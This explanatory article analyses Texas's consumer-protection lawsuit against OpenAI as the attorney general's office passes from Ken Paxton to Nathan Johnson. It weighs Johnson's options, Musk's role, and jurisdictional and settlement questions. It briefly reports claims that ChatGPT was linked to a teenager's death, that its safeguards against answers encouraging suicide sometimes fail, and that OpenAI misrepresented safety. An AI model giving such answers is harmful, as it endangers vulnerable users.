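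The "AI audit" is a review of Texas laws on consumer protection, competition and employment. Johnson promised to finish it within his first 30 days and give the legislature a list of changes. He told Axios that laws considered adequate three years earlier were already badly out of date. The SCOPE Act is about that old, and the legislature could amend its definition of a covered service to include chatbots. But an amendment would probably help Texas only with OpenAI's later conduct, and OpenAI could cite it as evidence that the original act did not cover ChatGPT.

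Johnson's attitude to Musk is the reverse of Paxton's. Talking Points Memo's *New Dem Texas AG Campaigned on Investigating Elon Musk* (2026) quotes a post in which Johnson wrote that it would be corruption to give Musk preferential access to state contracts because of his wealth and connections. After the election, Johnson promised "tremendous scrutiny" of any merger between Tesla and SpaceX, although the companies had not announced one. According to Ehsan's *Texas’ Next Attorney General Vows “Tremendous Scrutiny” of a Tesla–SpaceX Merger* (2026), a 1983 Texas law could let him slow such a deal.

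These statements could cause Johnson legal trouble. The First Amendment protects political spending and speech, and Musk spent and spoke a great deal in support of the opponents of Johnson's party. If Johnson sued xAI over Grok, Musk's lawyers could cite the Media Matters and ActBlue rulings against Paxton and argue that Texas was now retaliating against Musk. Johnson would have a good answer, because Virginia and Oregon have already sued over the same images. But he has given Musk more statements to quote against him than Paxton is known to have given OpenAI.

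### The case after Paxton's defeat

Paxton remains attorney general until Johnson takes office. Between the election and 1 December, his office dropped almost two dozen cases, according to Klibanoff. They included suits against the Council on American-Islamic Relations, the voting-rights group Jolt, a Catholic charity that helps migrants, and doctors in other states whom Texas accused of mailing abortion pills to Texans.

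None of the dropped cases Klibanoff named was against a technology company. Paxton could have withdrawn the OpenAI suit as easily as the others once it could no longer win him votes.

Johnson called the dropped cases "bogus" and told Klibanoff that Paxton was dropping them so that a new attorney general would not make a spectacle of throwing them out. If they had merit, he argued, Paxton would not be dropping them now. By the same reasoning, Paxton thinks the cases he keeps have merit, or at least expects Johnson to keep them. That is slight evidence against the view that the OpenAI suit was only a campaign stunt, but not against the view that Paxton filed it to help Musk, who would still benefit from it after the election.

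The early stages of the case are mostly about which court will hear it. Once a defendant is formally served with the petition, it has 30 days to try to move the case to federal court. OpenAI would have difficulty doing that. Federal courts hear many disputes between citizens of different states, but a state is not a citizen of any state, so they cannot take a case on that basis when a state sues in its own name. Texas is also suing only under its own laws. OpenAI can raise federal defenses, such as the First Amendment or Section 230, but a federal defense is not ordinarily enough to move a case.

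OpenAI has a better chance of delaying the case within the Texas courts. Like TikTok, it can ask the judge to move the case to another county. Altman, who lives in California, can argue that Texas courts have no power over him personally. He has to raise that objection before he responds to the accusations, and whichever side loses that argument can appeal immediately. Disputes like these often take months, so Johnson is likely to make the important decisions about the case.

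### What Johnson could do with it

The case will be about ten weeks old at the start of January. State attorneys general have very wide discretion to bring and drop suits, according to NPR, and Johnson has already indicated that he will use it. *Texas Republicans built the attorney general's office into a conservative machine* (The Gilmer Mirror, 2026) reports that he does not intend to enforce the state's law on which bathrooms transgender people may use, or to defend in the Supreme Court the law that puts the Ten Commandments in classrooms. He also plans to review cases he considers politicized, according to *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG* (Klibanoff, 2026).

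Johnson's simplest course is to continue Paxton's petition as it stands. Consumer protection is one of his priorities, and the DTPA count is a consumer-protection claim about a product that millions of people use. He would also avoid explaining to parents why Texas dropped a case about a teenager's death.

Amending the petition may suit Johnson better. A plaintiff in Texas can usually amend its claims without the judge's permission until a week before trial. Johnson could drop the SCOPE Act count, the weaker of the two, and keep the claim that OpenAI lied about safety. He could also drop the demand for a hold on new models, which would deprive OpenAI of its best argument that the suit is a favor to a competitor. Or he could keep that demand and seek the same condition for Grok in a separate case.

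Paxton did not sue under the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, the same law that covers deepfakes, but a new claim under it is also possible. The act forbids deploying an AI system in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or other self-harm. Intent would be difficult to prove against OpenAI, which has safeguards against such answers even if they sometimes fail. The act also requires the attorney general to give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing.

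Johnson could settle. The DTPA lets the state accept a company's written promise to change its conduct without requiring the company to admit that it broke the law. OpenAI would probably prefer one agreement with many states to ten separate ones, and it has already called for policies that cover the whole industry. Swain Wood, a lawyer who advises companies on dealing with attorneys general, told NPR that the election would probably produce more bipartisan coalitions on economic issues. Texas would gain bargaining power by joining the other states but lose some control over the terms.

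Withdrawing the lawsuit would be procedurally easy, because a plaintiff in a Texas court can drop its case at almost any point before it finishes presenting its evidence and can normally sue again later. It would be harder politically, because many Texans distrust AI companies. Businesses may still press Johnson to drop the case, since the Democrats who won these offices will also have to listen to large employers in their states, and part of OpenAI's Stargate data-center project is in Texas.

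Johnson also has to decide whether to keep Keller and Buzbee as outside counsel. He ran against corruption, and as a state senator he was a juror in the 2023 impeachment trial where Buzbee defended Paxton. He could keep Keller and remove Buzbee, or have the state's own lawyers take over. Depending on the contracts, Texas might still owe any lawyers it dismissed for their work.

The office last passed from one party to the other in 1999, when John Cornyn, a Republican, succeeded Dan Morales, a Democrat. Morales had won a $17 billion settlement from tobacco companies, which The Gilmer Mirror calls the largest any single state has obtained. Cornyn kept the settlement but spent years challenging the $3.3 billion in fees that an arbitration panel had awarded to Morales's outside lawyers. Johnson could likewise keep a case he thinks is sound and still question whom Paxton hired to run it.

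### How to read his decision

If Johnson continues the suit, that will be better evidence about its merits than about Paxton's motive. Johnson owes Musk nothing, has been openly hostile to him, and will have seen the state's evidence. Spending the office's money on the case would suggest that he thinks Texas can win, since he has no interest in helping Grok. But Paxton made his decision in October, and he could have brought even a sound case as a favor to Musk or to promote his own campaign.

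Johnson's decision would be imperfect evidence even about the merits, because he is also a politician and suing an AI company is popular with voters in both parties. He might keep a mediocre case in the hope of a large settlement or to avoid looking weak. If he dropped it, he might have decided that the claims lacked substance, but he could also have expected the SCOPE Act count to fail or wanted the lawyers for other work.

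Iowa and Kansas sued OpenAI on 14 October under Republican attorneys general, and both states elected Democrats to replace them. Including the Texas case, three of the suits will therefore pass from Republicans to Democrats in the same winter. Musk is not known to have spent nearly as much in either state as he did in Texas. If the new attorneys general in Iowa and Kansas continue their cases and Johnson drops his, the most likely reason would be something specific to the Texas petition or how Paxton's office prepared it. If all three continue, it will be harder to dismiss the suits as a Republican campaign project.

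Johnson may be able to answer the question about motive more directly, because he will control the office's records. These should include the drafts and contracts that reporters have not seen, and any messages with Musk's advisers. He told Klibanoff that part of his job was "to look at how the office was run", but would not say whether Paxton or his deputies would come under scrutiny. He has reason to be careful with this case. If the records showed that Paxton sued as a favor to Musk, publishing them would embarrass Paxton but also help OpenAI's lawyers attack a suit that Johnson might want to win.
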